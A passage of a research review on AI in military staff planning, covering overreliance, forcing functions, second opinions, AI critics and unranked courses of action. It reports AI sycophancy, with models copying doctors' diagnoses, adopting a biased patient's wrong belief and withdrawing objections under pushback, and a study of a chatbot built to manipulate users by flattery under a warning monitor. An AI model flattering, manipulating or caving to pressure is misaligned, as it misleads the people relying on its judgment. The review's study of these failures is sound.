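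- a 30-second wait before the suggestion appeared, with a message that the AI was processing the image;
- a button that revealed the suggestion on request;
- an unaided answer first, then the suggestion and a chance to revise.

The last three were the forcing functions. Each participant worked under two arrangements, with twelve scored questions in each, and the AI was wrong on three of the twelve. The main results combine the two ordinary AI arrangements and the three forcing functions:

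| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong choice followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient removed, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Wrong advice lowered people's accuracy in choosing which ingredient to remove by 41 percentage points, and cognitive forcing reduced that loss by 19 points. Even with forcing, participants would have done much better on those questions without AI.

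Across all questions, people did about equally well with forcing functions and with the ordinary AI arrangements, so forcing must have made them less accurate when the AI was right. Three-quarters of the questions came with good advice, so the averages imply that people removed the right ingredient on about 72 percent of those questions when given explanations and about 67 percent with forcing. This rough calculation shows that underreliance rose as overreliance fell.

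The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from one another. The experiment is therefore evidence for holding back the AI's answer in some way, but it doesn't show whether a headquarters should choose a timer, a button or an unaided first answer.

The study is also often cited for a trade-off between how well forcing functions work and how much people like them. The ratings only partly support this. On five-point scales, participants found the forcing systems significantly more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They trusted the forcing systems slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was significant. They found the task equally difficult with both kinds of system.

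The evidence for the trade-off is correlations between individual ratings and performance. Participants who trusted and liked their system more did worse when the AI was wrong. This could happen even if the design had no effect, because someone inclined to trust an AI will rate it highly and follow its wrong advice whichever version she uses. A fifteen-minute session about meals is also weak evidence of what officers would tolerate for months.

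### Who benefits from being made to think

Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and analysed participants above and below the median score separately. Among the high scorers, forcing raised the share of wrong-advice questions on which both choices were right from 2 to 11 percent. Among the low scorers, the share rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. They concluded that forcing mainly helps people who already like to think.

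The data don't fully support that conclusion. Both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 percent among high scorers and from 9 to 26 percent among low scorers. A significant result in one half and a non-significant one in the other doesn't establish that the halves differ. The high scorers also had more room to reduce their overreliance. With ordinary explanations, they followed the AI's wrong choice 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the low scorers, who more often made mistakes of their own. The high scorers trusted and liked the forcing systems less than the ordinary ones, while the low scorers rated the two about the same.

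Later findings on the trait are mixed. Cau (2025) found no significant difference in accuracy or mental load between high and low scorers who judged loan applications with AI help. In a study of psychiatric emergencies, discussed below, forcing failed particularly among low scorers. Swaroop and colleagues (2025) sorted people by behavior instead and identified a group of "over-reliers" who put in less effort when an AI helps them.

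A headquarters can choose how demanding a forcing step should be, even though it can't select its planners by personality score. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who are less inclined to think hard might benefit from stricter measures and still accept them. For example, a staff could replace a reminder to consider the draft's assumptions with a form that won't close until the planner has named one.

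### A pause before the answer

A forced wait works only if people use it to think about the problem. Buçinca and colleagues expected participants to form their own answer during the 30-second wait and then test the AI's explanation against it. Participants still had the photograph on screen and had little else to do. An officer with a radio, two phones and a half-finished overlay could easily fill the wait with other work.

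Half a minute is long enough to judge a plate of food but too short to assess a river crossing. A planner could use it to estimate a bridge's load limit or the fuel for one battalion's move before the model's figure appears. She would need hours to form a view of the main effort, and a delay that long amounts to staff-first drafting without the written record that makes that approach useful. Timers therefore suit the small factual queries of mission analysis better than a request for a whole COA.

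In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, time pressure from a ten-second countdown modestly increased the weight participants gave to the AI's advice. This gives some reason to think that hurry and anchoring are linked, but it doesn't show that an idle wait reduces anchoring.

### Advice only on request

An officer using a chatbot already works under something like this measure, because a chatbot gives advice only on request, unlike a system that continuously produces options. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether having to ask makes a difference. Ordinary volunteers recruited online in Germany did a task that passport officers do, deciding whether two photographs showed the same man. The advice came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5 percent of the pairs.

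In the first of three preregistered experiments, 80 people each judged 160 pairs of photographs. The model's verdict appeared automatically for half of the pairs, and participants had to press a key to see it for the other half. They asked for it on only 27 percent of the pairs when they had the choice. They tended to follow verdicts they had requested more than ones that appeared automatically, whether or not the verdicts were right. By not asking, they avoided some of the model's mistakes but also missed some of its correct answers. These effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy was about the same either way.

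The most likely explanation is that people ask for advice when they are unsure. On those pairs they have no firm view to weigh against the advice, so they accept it. A button therefore protects people who would have managed well enough alone, but not those who most need protection. The Marine students in Chapa and Cantu's study similarly used their model mostly outside their own specialities.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the model's verdict and could ask for a score showing how similar it rated the two faces. They asked on 13 percent of the pairs, and more often when the verdict was wrong (20 percent) than when it was right (12 percent). Those who asked were less likely to follow the verdict afterwards. They seem to have asked because they already doubted it, which suggests that asking for reasons means something different from asking for an answer. A bare percentage did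 not settle the doubt, so they often rejected correct verdicts, and the score did more harm than good.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of asking, because participants chose which pairs to ask about and probably chose the harder ones. But the overall comparison between the two arrangements is sound, and it gives no reason to expect that a request button will improve decisions.

A staff could require the planner to type her own estimate before the button brings up the model's answer, making every query a small human-first exercise. If she had no estimate, she would have to say so, and her section chief would then know that somebody else should check the answer.

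### Advice only on disagreement

Kokje and colleagues' third experiment removed the choice. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs without help and 40 with the model's verdict visible from the start. For the other 40, they decided first and saw the verdict only if it differed from their answer. They could then change their answer, and did so in 44 percent of the disagreements.

Both kinds of help beat working alone. Deciding first gave 93.2 percent correct and immediate advice about 92.3, a difference too small to be significant. The errors behind those totals were of different kinds:

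| Share of all decisions | Advice shown at once | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Person and model wrong together, no advice shown | – | 1.9% |

Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments together that holding advice back reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. That fits the request button but fits less well here, because both kinds of mistake became rarer on the pairs where advice appeared. People did reject 41 percent of the correct advice they saw under this arrangement, but they saw it only after making a mistake, so it appeared on exactly the pairs where they were most likely to be stubborn.

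The last row of the table shows the main weakness. On a quarter of the pairs that the model got wrong, the participant had made the same mistake alone, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Adding these shared errors to the accepted ones brings the total to 2.8 percent of decisions, compared with 2.1 percent under immediate advice. It is unclear why immediate advice did better on these pairs, since a wrong verdict that matches a participant's own wrong impression should reassure her. Each participant saw only three such pairs per arrangement, so the difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

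A system that reports only disagreements between the planners and the model will not flag an assumption they share. If both place the enemy reserve in the south because they worked from the same intelligence summary, the planners may take the absence of a flag as approval. The software could at least list the shared assumptions so that someone reads them before the war game.

A plan, unlike a pair of faces, also has no single verdict to compare. The software would have to decide which differences count, and officers would learn to ignore a long list of trivial ones. A headquarters that wants to use this measure should first write down the few points on which the planner must be told of a disagreement, such as the objective, the main effort, the expected location of the enemy reserve and the time of the first move.

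### Parts of an answer

Another approach gives people help immediately but leaves part of the work to them. De Jong, Paananen and colleagues tried this in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025). They had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network with links of different lengths, and 210 people correct spelling and grammar in short texts. The AI always suggested a solution, with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

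Partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further. If leaving part of the explanation out had helped by making people think, the partial version should have reduced overreliance more. The result is easier to understand if explanations helped by letting people check the suggestions. Someone who has all of the working for a path can add up the lengths and check the total, but with half of it she has to reconstruct the rest. Similarly, a logistics officer who can see the distance, speed and rest halts behind the model's arrival time in a march table is probably better placed to catch a mistake than one who sees only some of them.

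Withholding the recommendation may be more useful than withholding the reasons for it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this on 438 clinicians and 516 non-clinicians, who decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended a response, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI attached a descriptive flag to the case instead of recommending a response, their decisions stayed unbiased.

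This is one of the more encouraging results for military use, because many professionals took part and the measure takes no extra time. The chatbot experiment with online teams first suggested asking the model for facts about the ground and the enemy before reading its proposed COA, and this result strengthens the case for doing so.

Facts can still steer people. The X-ray tool that Fogliato and colleagues studied gave no instructions, yet its flags changed what the radiologists marked. Those flags were the answer the radiologists needed, whereas a flag on an emergency call leaves open whom to send. A planner who asks for facts about the northern bridge alone has already half chosen it. A better query covers the same facts for every crossing site in the area.

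### Questioning the draft

Many AI tools now show a plan before carrying it out, which gives people a chance to object. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about such a plan make people more critical of it. Their 214 online participants each reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying city council minutes. Three of the five plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps.

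One group had to choose a step the AI had included and identify the assumption behind it, either by picking from a list or writing their own answer. Another had to name the most critical step and work out what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth only clicked to proceed. Everyone then gave written feedback, which the researchers checked for mention of the planted error.

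People who looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest errors, and those who imagined a failed step overlooked the most. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither group differed significantly from people who did no exercise, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether either exercise is better than none. Doing both exercises was not measurably better than doing one, though participants rated the combination as the most helpful.

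When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted statistically for differences between people and tasks, the order of the groups reversed, and the assumptions group had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that the no-exercise group had. The adjusted model also shows people doing better on the tasks with errors, while the unadjusted figures show them doing worse. Because both patterns reversed, the model may have been predicting mistakes instead of correct answers. If so, the assumptions exercise beat no exercise by a wide margin. Ghosh and colleagues do not address the contradiction, so the paper's support for the exercise remains provisional.

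The no-exercise group was also a demanding comparison, because its members rated each draft twice and wrote feedback on it, with a bonus for good feedback. Most people who receive an AI draft at work do none of this, so the exercises might make more difference in an ordinary office than they did in the study.

Interviews with 12 other people show how the questions can help. Some had read only the draft until the exercise sent them back to the plan's steps, and many then returned to the source material. One participant realised that the AI had assumed access to information it did not have. Half preferred the assumptions exercise. A few found the what-if questions tiring, and one said the questions interrupted their thinking.

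This experiment is closer to evaluating a COA than the ones with meals or faces, because participants had to judge whether an approach was sound. The assumptions exercise also resembles normal staff work, since mission analysis already requires a list of assumptions. Planners could write down what each part of the model's draft takes for granted. For the northern bridge, they would have to write that the reserve stays in the south, which the draft may never state. However, Ghosh and colleagues had GPT-4o write the multiple-choice options. A staff should not copy this, because a model that has overlooked an assumption in its plan may well leave it out of the options too.

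A more direct version is to ask people to explain why the AI might be wrong. Ghosh and colleagues credit Buçinca's team with showing that this reduces overreliance, but the meal experiment did not test it. The closest evidence among these studies, from *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), is discouraging. 150 people planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to manipulate them, for instance by flattering them or favouring a brand. A separate program monitored the conversation and could warn them.

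Without warnings, people followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to type a reply to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either of the other figures. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that requiring a reply made the warning less effective, but there is no sign that it helped.

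One possible reason is that the reply distracted people from the decision. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite brain-imaging research in which people disregarded messages more often when the messages interrupted a task than when the same messages came at a quieter moment. In a command post, the end of a planning step would be a better time for questions about the draft than the middle of a calculation.

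### When people check

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) offer the most useful account of why some of these measures work. In five studies with 731 people, participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the maze. On this account people aren't simply lazy. They check when it is worth the trouble, and a rough version of the calculation would be:

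check if (chance the AI is wrong) × (chance the check finds the error) × (cost of the error) > cost of checking

Suppose a logistics officer thinks that the model gets one fuel estimate in ten wrong, that recalculating would reveal a mistake eight times in ten, and that an undetected mistake would delay the unit by five hours. Recalculating saves 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4 hours on average, or 24 minutes. She should do it if it takes ten minutes but not if it takes an hour, unless a mistake would have worse consequences than delay.

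The measures change different parts of this calculation. A forced wait reduces the extra time that checking takes, because people have to wait anyway. A full explanation makes checking easier if the reader can follow the working. A warning makes people think the AI is more likely to be wrong. Bonuses make errors more costly, and in one of the maze studies, higher pay for correct answers reduced overreliance.

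The meal experiment exposes a gap in this account. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so participants could have compared the list with the photograph in seconds and noticed that the main source of carbohydrates was missing. With ordinary explanations, they seldom did. They had no particular reason to suspect an omission, and people who read a list tend to check the items on it, not look for missing ones. The students in the War College exercise who never mentioned Taiwan were in a similar position. To catch what a draft leaves out, planners need a separate list to compare it with, such as the tasks in the higher headquarters' order.

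Checking can also be impossible. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing functions on 373 people who used a biased AI when making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies, and none reduced the bias, according to the summary by Poonsiriwong and colleagues. It is harder to judge the risk of violence from a case description than to estimate the carbohydrates on a plate. Someone who thinks longer about such a case may find more reasons to agree with the AI. The descriptive flags worked in a similar setting by changing what the AI told people, without asking them to think harder.

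Forcing can also help more when people often follow wrong advice. In the meal experiment, people given ordinary explanations followed wrong advice 64 percent of the time. In the face experiment with immediate advice, the figure works out at about 28 percent. Conditions are therefore most favourable for forcing when people can do the task fairly well alone, the evidence is in plain view, and they tend to accept the AI's answer without checking it.

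We can mostly only guess from people's answers whether they thought harder in any of these experiments. Fischer and Schraffenberger point out in *How to Measure Cognitive Engagement in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making?* that no simple method exists for measuring this, and propose developing a questionnaire. Until there is one, a headquarters could plant a few known errors in AI drafts during exercises and count how many its planners catch with and without a forcing step. It should also include correct drafts and count how many good recommendations the planners reject.

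Much of mission analysis meets the favourable conditions. An engineer can compare the model's bridge classification with the reconnaissance report, and a short pause or a required source may be enough to make her do it. But a planner has no information at hand that will settle the assumption about the enemy reserve. A forcing step can still make her write the assumption down, send it to the intelligence section as a question, and say when the staff needs an answer.

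## The AI as independent second opinion or critic

Once a staff has drafted its own plan, it can use the model in three ways. As a second opinion, the model produces a plan for the same operation without seeing the staff's. As a critic, it reads the staff's plan and lists objections without proposing an alternative. In a combined review, it does both, then lists where the two plans agree and differ.

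| Role | What goes in | What comes out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | The order, terrain, forces and intelligence | A complete COA | The staff dismisses it, or both plans repeat an error in the intelligence |
| Critic | The same material and the staff's plan | Objections | The model goes easy on the plan, or buries one serious objection among twenty trivial ones |
| Combined review | The same material and the staff's plan, ideally after the model has written its own | A second COA and a list of agreements and differences | The model copies the staff's plan, and the staff reads the agreement as confirmation |

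Suppose the staff has put its main effort at the northern bridge. An AI critic will probably look for faults in that crossing, such as artillery that cannot reach the far bank. It is less likely to point out that a ford ten kilometres south would avoid the problem. An AI giving a second opinion might choose the ford, but it won't explain what is wrong with the bridge. The combined review should supply both the alternative and the criticism, provided that the model makes its own plan before it reads the staff's work.

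### Why the second opinion needs a separate run

Sycophancy undermines an AI's second opinion when the model has already seen the first. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 copied the doctors' diagnoses after seeing them.

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, measured how much this tendency can reduce accuracy. They took 1,273 multiple-choice cases from a set of medical licensing questions and had one language model play the patient and another the doctor. In standard consultations, the patient described the case neutrally. In biased consultations, the patient gave the same facts but held to a wrong diagnosis throughout and stressed whatever supported it. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor model chose one of four answers.

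All six models did worse with the biased patient. GPT-4o fell from 82 to 74 percent correct, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64 to 25 percent, which is no better than guessing. The share of wrong answers that matched the patient's belief ranged from 47 to 81 percent. It would have been about a third if the extra mistakes had been random.

Instructions to the model did not help much. A prompt to watch for the patient's bias raised accuracy in some models and lowered it in others. A prompt to consider all relevant medical aspects raised accuracy more consistently, but only by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

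Zuo and colleagues then gave the finished conversation to a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, for the final answer. This improved accuracy with the biased patient in five of the six pairings, including a gain of almost 39 points in the weakest pairing. Part of the improvement came from o1-mini being better at diagnosis, since most pairings also improved considerably with the neutral patient.

The patient's bias lowered o1-mini's score by about 2 points when the model conducted the whole consultation, but by 5 to 15 points when it read a conversation that another model had conducted. A headquarters therefore doesn't regain an independent opinion by switching models if the new model reads the old conversation.

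The models dated from 2024, and the simulated patient was more stubborn than most real ones. The stronger models resisted better, so current ones may do better still. Diagnosis also differs from plan review, because each case had one right answer. But a staff's plan, like the biased patient's story, arranges the facts to support a conclusion already reached.

An independent opinion therefore needs a new session, with any memory of earlier conversations switched off. The planner gives the model the higher headquarters' order and the facts about terrain and forces, and saves the answer before anyone uploads the staff's plan. An officer, or the model in another session, can then compare the two plans.

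The supporting documents can still expose the AI to the staff's thinking. For example, an intelligence estimate may already place the enemy reserve in the south. Where time and classification rules allow, the planner should supply the reports behind the estimate. A similar problem arises if the staff used the same chat for mission analysis, because its assumptions are already in the conversation.

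### Asking several models

With Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT all on the Pentagon's portal, a planner could easily get second opinions from all three. *More Isn't Always Better* compared advice from one, three and five AIs, each right in 70 percent of cases. Participants predicted a person's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet again. Without advice, they were right about 64 percent of the time.

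Advice from three AIs led to better decisions than advice from one in the income and dating tasks, by 3 or 4 percentage points, but not in the reoffending task. Advice from five gave no further benefit. When the five AIs split three to two, reading their advice did not improve people's accuracy.

Agreement among the AIs had a much larger effect on what people did. In the income task with three AIs, people whose first answer differed from the majority switched to it 84 percent of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 44 percent when one dissented. People whose first answer was correct kept it against a wrong majority 21 percent of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 60 percent when one dissented. The other two tasks showed the same pattern less strongly. Unanimity also made people more likely to accept good advice, so their accuracy after a disagreement was only slightly higher.

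The AIs in this experiment were small prediction programs that the researchers had selected because they erred on different cases. Commercial language models learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share more of their mistakes. If three of them choose the northern bridge, their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be. Rather than count votes, the staff would do better to read any answer that differs from the others and find out why.

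### Who should settle a disagreement

Under human-first sequencing, the planner who wrote the first answer usually also decides whether to change it. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a poor arrangement because people are bad at telling right advice from wrong. They tested an alternative called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge the case separately and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without AI advice and breaks the tie.

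Suppose that each person is right with probability h, the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person sides with the correct one:

accuracy = h × a + h × (1 − a) × h + (1 − h) × a × h

If people are right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, their combined accuracy is 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83 percent, which is better than either alone. If people are right only 50 percent of the time, combined accuracy falls to 65 percent, far below the AI's, because the tie-breaker does no better than chance.

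Berger and colleagues applied the method to ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and rearrest. They paired people who had judged the same case without help and worked out what each pair would have decided with the AI. The method did better than ordinary AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data.

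The gain came from the disagreements. In every 100 cases, the person and the AI disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right on 21 of those:

| When the person and the AI disagreed | AI right (21 cases) | AI wrong (13 cases) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same person decides after seeing the advice | Accepts it in 34% | Rejects it in 80% | About 17.5 |
| A second person breaks the tie | Sides with the AI in 71% | Sides against it in 47% | About 21 |

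The people who received advice mostly kept their own answers, like the human-first radiologists in the X-ray experiment. In at least two of the datasets they had also answered first, so the objection applies to human-first sequencing as much as to AI-first work. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, but they did worse when the AI was wrong, because people often get the same cases wrong as an AI does. On all the cases the AI got wrong, the tree scored 12 points lower than ordinary advice. It scored higher overall because the AI was right 77 percent of the time, and a staff can't assume its model will predict an enemy that accurately.

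The comparison also favours the tree because the tree used a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, while the people with AI advice worked alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from having an extra person. No one in these datasets actually broke a tie, and a real tie-breaker would know that the case was contentious and might think about it differently.

Skill matters more in the tie-breaker's role. Participants did better with the tree than with AI advice when their partner was average or good, but worse when the partner was weak. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving senior experts for this role, since most cases never reach the tie-breaker.

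A staff could use the method for narrow questions. For example, if the staff expects the enemy reserve to reach the northern bridge within three hours and the model predicts it will stay put, the chief of staff could give the reports to an intelligence officer who has seen neither answer. The method is harder to use for choosing between two whole COAs, because the officer may prefer a third. It also doesn't catch mistakes that the staff and the model both make, and neither does showing the model's advice only when it disagrees with the staff.

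### Telling reviewers who wrote it

The tie-breakers in those datasets judged each case afresh. More often, an officer will review someone else's work with its conclusions in front of her, which raises the question of whether she should know if the author was an AI.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four radiologists who acted as second readers. They examined mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each mammogram showed boxes around suspicious areas, drawn by either another radiologist or a commercial AI, and the second readers could accept, dismiss or add to them. For a random half of the cases, they knew whether a radiologist or the AI had drawn the boxes.

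Second readers corrected a first reader's mistake in 19.1 percent of cases when they knew whether a colleague or an AI had drawn the boxes, compared with 13.6 percent when they did not. These figures combine human and AI first readers, so they don't show that an "AI" label made people more careful. Knowing that a colleague had drawn the boxes may have helped too.

The AI found about as many cancers as the radiologists but raised more false alarms. Final decisions were therefore less accurate after an AI first reading (80.8 percent) than after a human one (85.0 percent). When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI first reading, because second readers were more willing to overturn the AI's mistakes. They were best at rejecting false alarms over large, harmless calcium deposits, correcting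 63 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for harmless masses, which look more like cancer.

Readiness to overrule the AI also led to errors. Second readers dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked and none that a radiologist had marked. In six of the 13 cases, they didn't know whether the AI or a radiologist had drawn the boxes, so prejudice against machines can't fully explain the dismissals. Sossavi and colleagues suggest that the tumours were subtle and that frequent false alarms may have worn the readers down.

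Labelling each part of a plan with its author takes almost no effort, and this study gives a modest reason to do it. The second readers also had a summary of the AI's accuracy and typical failures before they started, which probably helped them decide what to doubt. Planners seldom have such a summary for a language model.

### The critic, from 1983 to now

Programs that criticise a person's plan are older than language models. *Medical Plan-Analysis* (Miller, 1983) described ATTENDING, which reviewed a physician's proposed plan for anaesthetising a patient and discussed its risks and the trade-offs between them. Trainee anaesthetists were already using it experimentally. In the same year, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe adapted ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer treatments, to critique the doctor's own plan.

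Their reasons had much more to do with doctors' dislike of earlier medical programs that told them what to do than with anchoring. Miller's companion paper, *ATTENDING*, argues that clinicians may find a critique more acceptable, and that it may avoid some social and legal drawbacks of a program that gives instructions. The same argument applies to a headquarters, where the commander is responsible for the decision.

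ATTENDING's focus on trade-offs is also worth copying. A planner already knows that every crossing is risky, so a useful critique tells her which risks the northern bridge carries that the ford does not, and the reverse. ATTENDING was an expert system that applied medical knowledge its builders had written down in advance, so its objections did not change when a confident physician disagreed. A language model, however, may withdraw an objection when the user pushes back, so a staff should save the first critique before anyone argues with it. When requesting the critique, the planner can also leave out who wrote the plan and how much the commander likes it.

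IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* describes a project that aims to build AI agents that critique war plans from the perspective of different military domains and flag weaknesses human planners have missed. US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025. A logistics agent and a cyber agent can each raise separate objections to a plan, but agents built on the same model may overlook the same things.

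In office software, researchers have used AI to critique its own output. *When Copilot Becomes Autopilot* (2024) proposed "provocations", short texts that appear beside an AI's suggestion and point out its weaknesses or alternatives to it. *It makes you think* (2025) tested them on 24 people drawing up shortlists with AI help. The system suggested criteria for judging the candidates and displayed provocations critiquing those criteria.

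Participants who saw provocations thought critically in many ways, from checking their understanding to evaluating the AI's reasoning. Their responses depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their own expertise, whether they felt responsible for the result, and whether the provocation gave them something they could act on. The study is qualitative and leaves measuring the effect to later work, so it can't show whether the shortlists improved. *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026) still cites this line of research as evidence that such small interventions can make users scrutinise AI output more closely.

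Time pressure makes it harder for a staff to use an AI critic's warnings. A planner with two hours left will skip a general warning that the plan may underestimate the enemy, but she may act on a note that the plan needs 60 fuel trucks and the unit has 45.

### A devil's advocate in the room

Most staff decisions happen in groups, where people may also keep objections to themselves. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI facilitator in 138 online groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates. All members saw some of the facts, but other facts were given to only one member, and each member's own facts pointed to a different candidate. The group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew, much as a staff has to combine what its sections know.

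In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 acted as a facilitator, following the chat and stepping in when it judged that would help. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It had not been told which candidate was best. Groups with the facilitator unanimously chose the right candidate 56.5 percent of the time, compared with 32.6 percent for groups without it. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or privately to each member, but participants preferred the shared version.

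This is a large gain, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from the devil's advocate, because every facilitated group could receive all three kinds of message. The measure also counted only unanimous groups, and facilitated groups were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the gain may reflect more agreement at the end rather than better judgment by each member. The participants were strangers of equal standing.

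The effect of an AI critic depends on rank within the group. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, formed 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior", with roles assigned at random. Instructions led the seniors to favour a safe option and the junior an ambitious one, and the seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In some groups, the AI posted its own counterarguments after every eight messages. In others, the junior could also send it a private objection, which the AI reworded and posted as its own.

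Juniors rated the overall experience higher when the AI made its own counterarguments, at an average of 4.92 out of 7, compared with 3.79 without AI. When the AI relayed the juniors' objections, the rating fell to 2.92, and their sense that they could speak safely fell from 4.25 to 3.17. Some had expected their view to carry more weight if the AI expressed it, then saw the seniors dismiss it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

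Final decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. The tasks had no right answer, so this doesn't mean the groups chose badly, but it suggests that a discussion can become more comfortable without changing the outcome. In interviews for *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior felt less alone because the AI also disagreed, while another thought that if the outcome would be the same anyway, it was better to save the energy and decide without AI.

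A staff could therefore let the model raise its own objections, which may make it easier for a captain to add hers. The staff should not use the model to raise the captain's objection anonymously. She may know something about the riverbed that nobody else does, and her colleagues can't question her about it if they think the point came from the model.

### Making the staff answer

Good criticism from humans has already gone unused in US military planning. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) describes a case from US Central Command, where Gerber served in 2012 and 2013 on the red team, a group assigned to challenge the command's own plans. In 2013 those plans assumed that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. The red team questioned both assumptions. Planners acknowledged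 its points, but nothing required them to present the alternatives to decision-makers, and they had no clear process for turning the alternatives into contingency plans. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

Gerber also explains that a war game can't replace this kind of review, because a plan can do well in one while resting on a false assumption about allies, supplies or politics. If the players all accept that the riverbed will bear tanks, the game won't test that assumption.

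She would require commanders to see the red team's findings and planners to record why they set any aside. US intelligence agencies have had a similar rule for their analysis since 2015. The same rule would suit a model's critique, with a limit on length so that planners don't waste time rejecting trivial points. The model could submit its five most serious objections, each tied to a line in the plan and to the evidence that would settle it. A named officer would accept or reject each one in a sentence, and the commander would see the rejected ones before choosing a COA.

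## Unranked options and the staff's duty to recommend

A critic is useful once the staff has a plan. Earlier, when planners are still looking for ideas, they can ask the model to draft several courses of action at once, without ranking them or recommending one. No single draft then acts as the anchor, and planners have to find their own reasons for preferring one.

COA-GPT, Goecks and Waytowich's prototype, already gave users several COAs to choose from. Asking for four COAs takes hardly longer than asking for one, so most of the extra time goes to reading them. Leaving the COAs unranked removes the most obvious influence on the reader, but subtler ones remain.

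### What still steers the reader

Even an unranked list has to put one option first. Candidates at the top of a ballot tend to gain a small advantage, mostly in contests that voters know little about, and a planner who reads Option 1 before she knows much about the situation is in a similar position. A language model may also list its most probable answer first, which would make the order effectively a ranking. Software could shuffle the options for each reader so that no option comes first for the whole staff.

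A COA with four phases and a neat sketch also looks better considered than one with three sentences, even if the model only had more doctrine to draw on for it. Names can influence the choice too, since few commanders would choose "Cautious Advance" over "Iron Hammer". A fixed template that numbers the options instead of naming them and gives each equal space would remove most of these effects.

A weak option can make a similar one look stronger. Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto described this decoy effect in 1982, in experiments on consumer choice. Suppose the model offers these three COAs for the river crossing:

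| Option | Time to secure the far bank | Expected casualties |
|---|---|---|
| A: northern bridge | 6 hours | 40 |
| B: southern ford | 9 hours | 20 |
| C: northern bridge, with a later artillery barrage | 7 hours | 50 |

Nobody should choose C, because A is both faster and less costly, though C is at least faster than B. Including C adds an easy comparison that favors A and draws attention away from the harder choice between A and B. Shane Frederick and colleagues later found this effect mainly when people compared numbers in a table, and seldom when they saw pictures or read descriptions. A staff is therefore more susceptible to the effect when it compares COAs in a table than when it looks at the sketches, and it should remove any option that is worse than another on every criterion before making the table.

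People also tend to choose a middle option over two extremes. Officers have long known how to exploit this by adding a "throwaway COA" only to make the preferred one look reasonable. A model could produce the same pattern unintentionally, because a request for three different COAs invites a bold one, a cautious one and one in between.

Assumptions common to every option are harder to spot, because comparing the options doesn't reveal them. In the COA-GPT experiment, the map had four bridges and the mission text required crossing "via multiple bridges", which ruled out massing the whole force at one bridge. Each unit also received one order at the start and followed it until the battle ended or a new COA replaced it, so no option could make one unit wait until another had crossed.

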